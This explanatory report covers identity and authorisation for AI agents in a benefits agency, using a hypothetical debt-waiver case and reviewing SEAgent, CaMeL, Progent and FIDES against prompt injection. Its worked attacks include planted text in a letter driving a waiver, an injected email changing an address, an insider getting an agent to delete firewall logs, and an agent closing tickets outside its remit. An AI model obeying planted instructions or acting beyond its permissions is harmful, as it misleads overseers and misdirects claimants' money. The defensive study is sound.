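The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. In October, Booth and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). These have a wider scope, covering consumers' agents as well as those of organisations, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and NIST plans demonstrations in both settings. Under the principles, every agent has its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and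 revocable. Its permissions are also kept separate from its own decisions about what to try.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. In mid-November it was still collecting comments. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The centre had not yet published its practice guide, which will include worked examples from its laboratory. So an agency that wants to accept claimants' agents in 2026 can use established standards for the tokens, but has no finished NIST guide to follow.

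### What human representatives already do

Governments have long let people appoint someone to deal with an agency for them, and some of these arrangements already contain the limits that an AI agent needs. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, offers taxpayers two forms. Form 8821 lets a named person or firm see the taxpayer's confidential tax information but not argue the taxpayer's case. Form 2848, a power of attorney, lets a qualified representative act for the taxpayer. On both forms, the taxpayer specifies the kind of tax and the years. Form 2848 also limits further delegation, since the representative may appoint a substitute only if the taxpayer has expressly allowed it.

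Norway and the Netherlands do more of this online. Altinn, a Norwegian government platform, lets a person or business give somebody else access to a single public service or a group of them. DigiD Machtigen, a Dutch system, lets people authorise someone else to use particular government services for them. The representative signs in with their own DigiD, the national sign-in. If Rosa lived in the Netherlands and the service took part, her sister could help her without knowing her password and would be identified to the service as a representative.

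An agency could extend such a register to agents instead of building a separate system, but it shouldn't copy the permissions unchanged. A power of attorney can be broad because the representative is a person who can ask what the client meant, or refuse. Bucci and Lu point out that automated systems don't exercise this kind of judgment, so vague limits are more dangerous when given to them. Rosa might reasonably trust her sister with "anything to do with my benefits", but her agent needs the two actions spelled out.

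Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what their representative does if a reasonable outsider would believe the representative had permission. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents. A token that states the agent's permissions would leave less room for argument, because the agency could check them instead of relying on appearances.

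### What a valid token can't establish

A valid token shows that Rosa authorised her agent to request a waiver, but not that she wants this particular request. Suppose she believes that the agency calculated the debt wrongly and tells her agent to sort it out. The agent requests a waiver, stating that she accepts the amount but can't afford to pay it. The token is valid, the action is within its limits and the intersection rule allows it, yet Rosa wanted to dispute the debt.

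Prompt injection can have the same effect. If an email to Rosa contains a planted instruction, her agent, which is allowed to change her address, might change it to a stranger's. A more detailed grant would stop this, because Rosa could approve one specific address and the agency could refuse any other. She can't approve the waiver request this way until her agent has written it.

Bucci and Lu describe a persistent gap between the authority a person means to give and the authority a computer system can record. A credential may permit a type of action without recording its purpose, so an agent can stay within its authorisation and still act against the person's intent. Longer lists of permissions narrow the gap, but the person may not know in advance what to forbid.

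The agency could show Rosa the finished request and ask her to confirm it, though people who have to confirm every small step soon stop reading. It could also send her a copy of each request and let her withdraw it before Daniel decides, so that mistakes are easy to undo. American commercial law offers a partial model. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, can relieve a person of the consequences of a mistake they made with an automated system if the system gave them no reasonable way to correct it.

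## How should an agency separate citizen actions from staff actions?

Limiting Rosa's agent to requesting a waiver is useful only if the agency's own systems distinguish requests from decisions. The safest design uses separate software for each. The citizen-facing agent can create a request but has no means of deciding it. A staff process with its own credentials and tools then handles the request, and Daniel decides whether to grant the waiver.

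### Two agents with a request between them

The agency's public assistant needs tools only to look up guidance, read the signed-in visitor's own file, change her address and create a waiver request. Its developers leave out the tool for granting waivers. The debt system also rejects any command to grant a waiver sent with the assistant's credentials, in case the assistant finds a route the developers overlooked.

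Only a record with fixed fields passes to the staff side. Software takes the case number from Rosa's sign-in and always sets the record's type to "request". Her letter is attached under her name. If she asks the assistant to cancel her debt, it can at most produce a waiver request, and a bad summary of her question can't turn it into an order.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separate agents for different roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with strict controls on what one agent hands to another. On the staff side, Daniel's assistant would be the reader and would have no tool for changing records. A separate program would record the decision after Daniel had entered it in the case system himself.

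The agency also has to look for side effects of the actions it allows. A case study in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that should only draft replies and route cases. During a surge in demand, it begins to close tickets because some reply and routing actions automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases. In the safer version, the agent can't send replies or change a ticket's status, and any attempt to do so pauses it and alerts the team. A benefits agency could make a similar mistake if it let an agent add labels to files and the label "hardship accepted" automatically stopped debt collection. The agent could then make part of Daniel's decision.

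### Submitted, checked, decided and paid

Suppose the agency has already recovered part of the overpayment from Rosa's benefit, and a full waiver means refunding that money. Her request then passes through four states.

| New state | Who may cause the change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Rosa, her representative or an authorised agent | The debt is Rosa's, and the sender may request a waiver for her |
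| Checked | The overnight program | The form is complete and the debt exists |
| Decided | Daniel | The case is his, the amount is within his limit and he has no conflict of interest |
| Paid | A payments officer other than Daniel | Daniel granted the waiver, and the amount and bank account are correct |

The system accepts these changes only in this order, so nobody can move a request straight from "submitted" to "paid". The overnight program may return an incomplete form, but it may not refuse a waiver, because a refusal is also a decision. It also should not be able to leave a request in the first state indefinitely, because that would amount to refusing it without anyone having decided to. The agency can set a deadline after which a person has to look at the request.

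Rosa may withdraw her request before Daniel decides. If she wants to change it, her agent should submit a new version, which starts again at the first state. Otherwise the agent could raise the amount after Daniel had approved a smaller one. His decision should identify the case, the amount and the version he saw. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands, which would let the payment system detect any later change.

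The Government of Canada wants a person to review or confirm any agent action that approves something, spends money or updates a record, unless the action has a demonstrably low impact and staff can easily reverse it. Adding a missing postcode might qualify for this exception, but a refund to the wrong account would not, because the agency may never recover the money.

### When may a program make the decision?

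The agency has authorised Daniel to decide on Rosa's waiver. Whether a program could take his place is a legal question.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as a decision that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Those powers come from an Act of Parliament or an order under the Crown's prerogative. Forgiving Rosa's debt would fit the definition if her agency were a Canadian federal department.

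Complying with the directive does not mean that a department has the power to automate. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments have to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and the lawyers can confirm whether the programme has the authority it needs.

The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. The guide's examples suggest how it would treat the software around Rosa's waiver:

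- It would not cover a chatbot that only directs her to government websites.
- It would not cover a program that only checks whether she has filled in every mandatory field.
- It would cover a program that sorts requests by complexity using criteria that the machine has defined.
- It would cover an assistant that summarises her circumstances for Daniel or recommends an answer.

Software that applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, is also outside the directive. If a regulation cancelled every debt below a fixed amount, a program that applied it would probably be outside the directive too. A rule about "hardship" requires judgement, so the directive would cover software that assessed hardship. Some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt because of the laws that created them.

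Before a department uses a system that the directive covers, it completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Impact | Score | Who may make the final decision, in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | The system or a person |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system or a person |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person |

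The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft wording in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV and let staff override the system at every level. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

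The score can therefore determine whether a person has to decide. The questionnaire gives up to 169 points for risks and up to 77 for consultation and safeguards. Let $R$ be the risk points and $M$ the points for consultation and safeguards. The final percentage is:

$$S = \frac{100}{169} \times \begin{cases} 0.85R & \text{if } M \ge 0.8 \times 77 \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A waiver system with 90 risk points would score 53%, or Level III. If the department also earned at least 62 points for consultation and safeguards, the score would fall to 45%, or Level II. Under the 2023 text, the system could then decide alone, so a department with good safeguards elsewhere may no longer have to keep a person at the final step, although it can choose to. Because Rosa could lose her home if she were wrongly refused, an agency might automate small grants but send every possible refusal to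 Daniel.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when national law authorises the automation and includes suitable safeguards. Canada's rules would cover the summary by Daniel's assistant, but Article 22 generally would not if Daniel really made the decision himself.

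A nominal decision by Daniel may not be enough. Guidance published by the Dutch data protection authority in July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. If Daniel approved every recommendation without opening the letters, the agency would struggle to show that he had made the decisions himself.

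The Government of Canada also warns that staff may gradually start treating an agent's summaries and rankings as decisions. It recommends that experts occasionally do the same tasks by hand and compare the results. For Daniel, that could mean deciding a few waivers from the original documents before he sees what the assistant wrote.

### Which cases are Daniel's?

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. Daniel has the caseworker role, which includes permission to grant waivers. This system is easy to administer because the agency can give a new caseworker the role instead of assigning each permission separately. But the role alone would let Daniel grant a waiver in any of the agency's cases.

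Suppose the agency employs 400 caseworkers with 150 cases each. If the system checks only their role, each caseworker can act on all 60,000 cases, and so can any assistant with the same permissions. If it also checks whether the case is assigned to them, each can act on only 150. A misled assistant could then do much less damage, and it couldn't open Tomasz's file if his case belonged to another caseworker.

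Attribute-based access control adds such checks. Attributes are facts about the person, the record or the circumstances, such as who has the case and how large the debt is. The rule for granting a waiver might be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{allow}(u,c) = {} & \text{role}(u) = \text{caseworker} \\
& \land\ \text{assigned}(c) = u \\
& \land\ \text{amount}(c) \le \text{limit}(u) \\
& \land\ u \notin \text{conflicts}(c)
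\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u$ is the person who wants to decide, $c$ is the case, and $\land$ means "and". Daniel may grant the waiver only if he is a caseworker, the case is assigned to him, the debt is within his limit, and he is not listed as having a conflict of interest.

The rule is only as reliable as these facts. A supervisor should control assignments, because if Daniel can assign cases to himself, the second condition won't stop him from acting on any case he likes. The amount should come from the debt system, not from Rosa's letter or a model's summary of it. When Daniel is on holiday, the supervisor can assign his cases to a colleague until a fixed date, which is safer than giving every caseworker access in case somebody is away.

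Agents need narrower roles than "caseworker". In a July 2026 blog post, Microsoft recommends basing an agent's roles on small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, instead of on teams or organisation charts. It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing. Microsoft sells software for managing permissions, so it benefits from this advice, but the problem it describes is familiar. A team gives an agent broad read access because the first task only requires reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than it intended.

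Microsoft also warns that several reasonable roles can be dangerous in combination. For example, if one role lets an agent correct bank details and another lets it release refunds, an agent with both could send Rosa's money to a stranger.

### No single person or agent controls a payment

Separation of duties means that no one person or agent may both prepare and approve a payment. When Daniel grants the waiver, the case system prepares a refund on his authority, and a payments officer has to approve it. The officer checks that Daniel's decision exists, that the amount matches it and that the money is going to the account on Rosa's file, but doesn't reassess Rosa's hardship.

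An agent doesn't count as a second person if it uses the first person's authority. If Daniel's agent prepares a refund and Daniel approves it, he is responsible for both steps, even if the log shows two accounts. The payment system therefore has to compare the people responsible for the two steps as well as the account names.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and several agents and a human approve actions with high stakes. How much a second agent adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one letter in 100 misleads each agent. If their mistakes are independent, only one letter in 10,000 will mislead both. If both agents use the same model and read the same letter, the figure could be close to one in 100. The second agent is more useful if it never sees the letter and only compares the recorded decision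 with the payment.

The same agencies advise against letting agents change their own permissions. They also advise against letting an agent delegate without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Without these limits, an agent allowed only to prepare refunds might give itself or a helper agent permission to approve them.

### A caseworker who is also a claimant

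Suppose Daniel, a caseworker, also receives a benefit from the agency and owes it money. He may request a waiver as a claimant and grant one as a caseworker. If the system combined his permissions, he could approve his own request.

To prevent this, the agency has to know that Daniel's private and staff accounts belong to the same person. It should use this link only to put him on the list of conflicts for his own case, and never to give his private account or agent a caseworker's permissions.

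Relatives are harder to deal with. If Daniel's mother claims a benefit, he may help her as her representative, using the public website and his private account, but he shouldn't open her file in the staff system. The agency probably has no list of its employees' relatives, so its software can block him from her file only if he declares the relationship.

Daniel may also move to the agency's training department. The agency then has to end his caseworker role, reassign his cases and deal with any agents still working on his authority. Those agents are easy to forget because they can continue without him. The Government of Canada wants an owner's agents paused, reassigned or deactivated when the owner leaves a role, unless another person explicitly takes responsibility for them.

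While Daniel is both a staff member and a claimant, he should choose one role when he signs in, and the system should keep him in it for the whole session. If he types "waive the debt on my case", he might mean a case assigned to him or his own claim. An assistant that inferred his role from the conversation could guess wrong and give him the wrong permissions, and text in a claimant's letter could influence its guess.

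If each session has a fixed role, the assistant may still misunderstand an employee, but the misunderstanding can't give him new powers. In a staff session, the conflict-of-interest rule blocks any decision on his own debt. In a private session, the assistant can do no more than file a request.

To change roles, Daniel should have to sign in again and start a new conversation, with no text or tokens carried over from the old one. The agency can still withdraw his permissions during a session, but nothing he or the assistant writes can add to them. The same arrangement works for Rosa's sister, who could choose to act on her own claim or as Rosa's representative.

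### Checking permission at every call

An agent may work through a list of cases for hours, and its permissions can change in that time. Suppose Daniel's assistant starts at 9:00, when Rosa's case is assigned to him. At 11:00 he realises that he knows her, and his supervisor gives the case to a colleague. At 14:00 the assistant tries to open her file. The system will refuse if it checks permissions at every call, but it will open the file if it checked them only at 9:00.

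In joint guidance from May 2026, ASD's ACSC and five other cyber security agencies give an invented example of the damage that can follow when a system checks permissions only at start-up. An agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation connects a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, it can still call sensitive account functions. The attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation has not separated them properly.

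A check at each call could have blocked the account functions, but it would not have fixed the weak separation between agents. A benefits agency needs both the check and stronger separation, especially if the same supplier provides its public assistant and its payment software.

The six agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that decides whether each caller may take the requested action at that moment. The case, debt and payment systems would all consult it, so the agency could change a rule in one place. But one wrong rule could then affect every system, and the guidance also advises against relying on a single security mechanism. Microsoft recommends that each receiving system check identity, role and scope again instead of trusting the program that coordinates the work. The debt system can follow both recommendations by consulting the central service directly and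 making its own basic checks, such as whether Daniel has recorded a decision. If the central service doesn't respond, the debt system should stop and refer the case to a person.

These checks work only if the systems know which agent is calling. Several of the other technical controls in the guidance serve this purpose or limit what a genuine agent can do:

- Each agent has its own identity and cryptographic keys. A register links that identity to authorised roles, and systems refuse any agent or key that is not listed.
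- The organisation regularly compares the register with the agents that are actually running.
- Agents and services prove their identities to each other when they connect, and an agent provides fresh proof before every privileged call.
- An agent receives credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them, and loses any extra permissions when the task ends.
- Designers or operators determine which actions need a person's approval, and the agent has no say in this.

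The guidance is based on expert judgement and reports no measurements of how much these controls reduce unauthorised actions. The agencies acknowledge that standards and evaluation methods are still immature, and they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, even with these controls.

Even knowing exactly which agent is calling would not be enough. In another of their invented examples, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent is genuine and its permissions cover both actions, so it deletes the logs. To prevent this, the system would have to check the insider's permissions as well as the agent's.

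## What can block an out-of-role action when the agent attempts it?

Suppose Daniel's agency has left the waiver command in his assistant after all, and Rosa's letter misleads the model into calling it. The call comes from a genuine agent with Daniel's token, and Rosa's case is one of his, so the call would pass checks on his identity, role and caseload.

The model's tool call is still only a request, so a policy check can refuse it. To do so, the check must have access to a record of what the model had read before it proposed the call.

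### Labels, a graph and a short list of rules

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026 alongside their definition of escalation, keeps such a record. Its three main parts are labels, a graph and rules.

Each tool gets five labels.

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool works on | Local, external, physical |
| What it does | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity of the operation | Low, moderate, high |
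| Integrity of its output | Trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy of its output | General, personal |

Agents get an integrity label, and an unverified agent from another company counts as "unfiltered". Databases that agents search for relevant text get both integrity and privacy labels.

As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone. Each user, agent, tool call and database is a point, and an arrow shows that information has passed from one point to another.

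A rule names a path through the graph, the labels that the points on it must have, and a response: allow, deny or ask the user. The most important one covers any path of this form, where the star stands for anything in between:

$$\text{tool } A \rightarrow * \rightarrow \text{tool } B$$

SEAgent denies the call to $B$ if $A$ is external and its output unfiltered, and if $B$ writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Ji and colleagues wrote three more rules for their tests, all of which also deny:

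- Highly sensitive personal data may not flow to a tool that sends email.
- Text from an unfiltered database may not lead to a call above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may not cause such a call either, even through another agent.

SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call.

### Rosa's letter in the graph

Suppose the agency has labelled the tool that fetches letters as external and unfiltered, and the waiver tool as a highly sensitive write operation. The attack then takes five steps.

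1. Daniel asks for a summary of the letter. The graph has an arrow from Daniel to his assistant.
2. The assistant calls the letter tool, which adds a point for the tool and an arrow to it.
3. The tool returns the letter, which adds an arrow back to the assistant.
4. The model treats Rosa's sentence as an instruction and proposes a waiver. The graph now contains a path from the letter tool through the assistant to the waiver tool.
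5. The path matches the first rule. SEAgent blocks the call before it reaches the debt system and warns Daniel.

SEAgent can deny the waiver without determining whether the letter is malicious, so it would also deny it if the letter were honest and Daniel had asked his assistant to read the letter and then grant the waiver.

The last step depends on whether the tool that opens scanned letters is labeled "local" or "external". Ji and colleagues call a tool "local" if it works on local resources such as files, and "external" if it contacts outside services. If the agency keeps the letters on its own server, it would naturally label the tool "local". The first rule would then not match, and SEAgent would allow the waiver. To avoid this, an agency has to label text by who wrote it instead of where it is stored.

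The graph also has to work across several requests in one conversation. If SEAgent kept every arrow, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated action in the afternoon. If it cleared the graph but left the letter in the model's context, the letter could cause a later waiver and the graph would not show the connection. SEAgent therefore clears both the graph and the context after each request. It stores past requests and tool results separately, and a second model picks the ones needed for the next request. Those entries return to the context with their arrows, so yesterday's letter still counts as a source if the assistant uses it today.

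### How often attacks got through

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two sets of simulated attacks. In InjecAgent, planted instructions are meant to make an agent use a harmful tool or send out private data. Ji and colleagues added attacks in which the instructions are planted in a searchable database. The second set, AgentDojo, covers banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central "hub" plans the work and isolated "spokes" run the tools.

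| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful tool use | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, planted database text | 49.67–80.00% | Hub: 42.98–54.55%; spokes: 3.27–5.88% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
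| AgentDojo, office work | 26.46% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

On the InjecAgent benchmark, SEAgent's rules were triggered about as often as the unprotected agent followed injected instructions. The model was still being misled, but the software blocked the resulting tool calls, which is what an agency should want from a policy check.

But the zeros are less impressive than they look. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for these kinds of attack, and people corrected the labels. The attacks also came from fixed sets, so nobody was looking for a way round the rules. In the evaluation section, Ji and colleagues don't name the model that ran the agents, so the unprotected rates are hard to compare with those of current models.

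The evidence is thinnest for requests passed between agents, which matter to an agency whose public assistant can message a staff agent. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such requests, so they used a case study. In it, a browsing agent from an unverified source told a smart-lock agent to open the front door whenever the user searched the web. In existing multi-agent systems, the lock agent obeyed, although the browsing agent had no access to the lock. SEAgent blocked the call because its path began at an unverified agent.

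They also attacked earlier defences in their smart-home example. When planted text reached IsolateGPT's hub, the hub opened the door. In another test, the owner asked the agent to read a message and then let a guest in. IsolateGPT gave an intermediate step to a spoke without detailed permission checks, and text in the message led that spoke to open the door.

### What SEAgent did to ordinary tasks

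A system that refused every call would also score zero on attacks, so Ji and colleagues measured usefulness by running 214 harmless tasks from API-Bank, which has 52 tools for things like alarms, hotel bookings and health records. "Correct" in the table is the share of tool calls that matched the expected ones, including their details. A false alarm is a harmless task that the defence flagged as an attack.

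| Tools needed | Correct, no defence | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent took 9 to 13 seconds per task, about as long as the unprotected agent. IsolateGPT took 22 to 64 seconds.

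SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues write that an operator could prevent this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let planted text through.

For that test they merged each conversation into one request and switched off SEAgent's memory. When they kept the original conversations and switched the memory on, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. They call this a modest difference, but on tasks with two tools correctness fell from 74.39% to 50%. The model also processed about a third more text, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. They did not report how often this version raised false alarms, although it is closer to how Daniel would work.

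A third test gave teams of agents 30 travel tasks and 30 mortgage tasks. With SEAgent, overall success rose from 71.97% to 74.24% for travel and from 52.46% to 63.11% for mortgages. The agents processed 32% and 39% less text, because the memory passed on only what seemed relevant, and each policy check took less than a hundredth of a second. But the tools existed only as descriptions, so Ji and colleagues did not label them or enforce any rules. The test therefore measures SEAgent's overhead but can't show whether its rules interfere with the agents' work.

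None of these tests measured security and usefulness on the same tasks. AgentDojo could have, because it includes legitimate work for the agent, but Ji and colleagues report only attack success on it. Many office tasks involve reading a message and then acting on it, and the first rule would deny some of them.

### Where the design does not fit a public office

If Rosa tells the agency's public assistant to cancel her debt, the graph contains an arrow from Rosa to the assistant and another to the waiver tool. All four rules start from a tool, a database or an unverified agent, so none of them matches and SEAgent allows the waiver.

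Ji and colleagues isolate malicious users by giving each user a separate context, graph and memory, so nothing Rosa types can affect Tomasz's session. They therefore left malicious users out of their experiments. Isolation would prevent leaks through shared memory, but it does not help with the debt, because Rosa's and Daniel's sessions both connect to the same debt system. The agency also cannot isolate Daniel from Rosa completely, since his job is to read what she sends.

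Adding a rule about claimants would not be simple either. The graph includes users, but the published rule language can refer only to agents, tools and databases, so it cannot express "a claimant may not cause a waiver".

The "ask" response has a related problem. SEAgent asks the user, who can block the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. In a household, the user owns the door and so has the right to decide. On the agency's website, the user is Rosa, so she could approve her own waiver and permanently allow similar calls.

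Wrong labels are another risk. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators label the 80 InjecAgent tools separately. Agreement was 0.95 overall on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. One disagreement concerned a tool for opening web pages, the kind of tool through which Atlassian's Rovo leaked files. The annotators labeled it an "execute" tool of moderate sensitivity, and o1 labeled it a "read" tool of low sensitivity. With o1's labels, the first rule would not apply to it.

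SEAgent may also fail to match long chains. The published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, and "tool, anything, tool" has three places. If a letter passes through the public assistant and then Daniel's before it causes a waiver, the path has four. Ji and colleagues describe SEAgent blocking an instruction that passed through two agents, so their software may not apply the same-length rule strictly. An agency should test this before relying on it.

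A public service could keep SEAgent's graph but would have to change much of what surrounds it:

- The system should deny any agency action that no rule allows.
- People need labels too, with their role and the cases they may act on.
- Each document needs a label for its author. One case file can contain both Daniel's notes and Rosa's letters, and the same tool opens both.
- Questions should go to somebody who could take the action personally, and only the agency should be able to create exceptions.

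The debt system should still make its own checks, because SEAgent sees only the calls that pass through it.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the letter

CaMeL, a design from 2025, stops planted text from determining the agent's actions. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole sequence of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads documents and extracts what the plan needs. If Daniel asks for a summary, the plan is to fetch the letter, summarise it and show him the result, and nothing in the letter can add another step.

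According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the agent's plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and software checks each call based on where its data came from. The paper adds that some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

A request such as "sort out Rosa's case" is harder, because CaMeL has to choose the steps before anyone has read the file.

Two evaluations from November 2026 found that CaMeL stopped most attacks but completed few tasks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested each combination of model and defence in 1,433 runs under attack, based on 90 tasks. Fewer than 2% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded. It completed only 13.3% of tasks without an attack and 13.9% under attack. The evaluators wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, so better policies might have produced better results.

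*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) first used a selection of existing test cases, and none of the attacks succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded with CaMeL, which scored 27.5% for utility. With another defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and utility was 90%. An agency might reasonably prefer that defence for drafting letters and CaMeL for anything connected to a payment.

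### Progent lists the permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule allows, which is the opposite of SEAgent's default. Its rules list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them, meaning details of the call such as a case number or amount.

A language model writes the first list from the user's request. For Daniel's summary, it might allow the assistant to read documents in Rosa's case and nothing else. As the assistant works, the model can propose changes. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows. Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if it allows nothing new:

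$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, which can prove such statements for all possible values, does the comparison. Lowering a refund limit from £500 to £300 would pass, but raising it to £800 or adding the waiver tool after reading Rosa's letter would need approval. The letter may mislead the model that proposes changes, but that model can't approve its own proposal.

Using GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving the agent's usefulness. On ASB, a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed and zero when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of proposed policy changes were expansions. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful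 tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. If Rosa asks the public assistant to cancel her debt, a policy written from her request might allow the waiver tool. Progent lets an organisation add fixed rules that take precedence over those written for a task, and the agency would have to forbid waivers in the fixed rules.

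*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing those rules correctly and completely, which is error-prone. It also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so a letter could still distort the summary Daniel reads.

Another evaluation, *INFUSE* (2026), was much less favourable. It tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control with five models, on 200 combinations of attack and task for each. In nine of the ten comparisons with an undefended agent, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the test could not show that the defence helped. Progent also cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the evaluators measured it. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two designs. Even so, an agency should not expect published results to carry over to its own version.

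### FIDES labels each piece of information

Microsoft's FIDES attaches labels to pieces of information as well as to tools. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels for who may read something and who may have written it. When the agent combines two texts $x$ and $y$, the readers and writers of the result are:

$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

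$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Rosa and Daniel may read one letter, and Tomasz and Daniel may read another, only Daniel may read a note that draws on both. FIDES would block an agent from sending the note to Rosa. The note's possible writers include Rosa and Tomasz, because either of their letters could have influenced it.

The policies that Costa and colleagues describe mostly use a simpler division into trusted and untrusted. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if everything that shaped it is trusted. An agency could use the list of writers to be more exact. Let $W$ be everyone whose text may have shaped a call $c$, and $P_w$ the actions that person $w$ may take. The system would allow the call only if:

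$$c \in \bigcap_{w \in W} P_w$$

If Rosa and Daniel wrote the text the assistant was processing, it could request a waiver but not grant one. This would apply the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted by default, so the agency would also have to give Rosa's chat messages her label.

Such rules would soon stop the assistant from doing anything, because one letter would affect all its later calls. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the letter in memory and shows the model only a name for it. A separate model without tools can read the letter and write a summary, which FIDES also hides from the main model. The main model can then pass the summary on to Daniel without reading it.

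The main model sometimes needs an answer from the letter to choose its next step. FIDES can restrict that answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept a yes-or-no answer even for a consequential action, because one bit of information leaves almost no room for planted instructions. But if the question is whether Rosa's letter shows hardship and a yes triggers the waiver, that bit is enough to cancel her debt. An agency should therefore not make this exception for agency actions.

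With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, practical attacks worked against FIDES too, so the labels don't prevent these attacks unless software acts on them.

The protection covers information that the agent copies or passes on, but not what an observer can infer from its choices. If Daniel's assistant contacted a hardship charity only about claimants with a serious illness, the charity could infer from the contact alone that a claimant was seriously ill.

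The results so far are hard to rank, because the testers used different models, attacks and versions of each design.

| Design | Tester | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Its designers, on AgentDojo | 39.14% reduced to 0% | Not reported for this benchmark |
| Progent | Its designers, on AgentDojo | 39.9% reduced to 1.0% | Little loss |
| Progent | *INFUSE* | No clear reduction | Loss of 64–75% on three of four models |
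| FIDES | Its designers, on AgentDojo | None | 8–16% more tasks than a basic agent under enforced policies |
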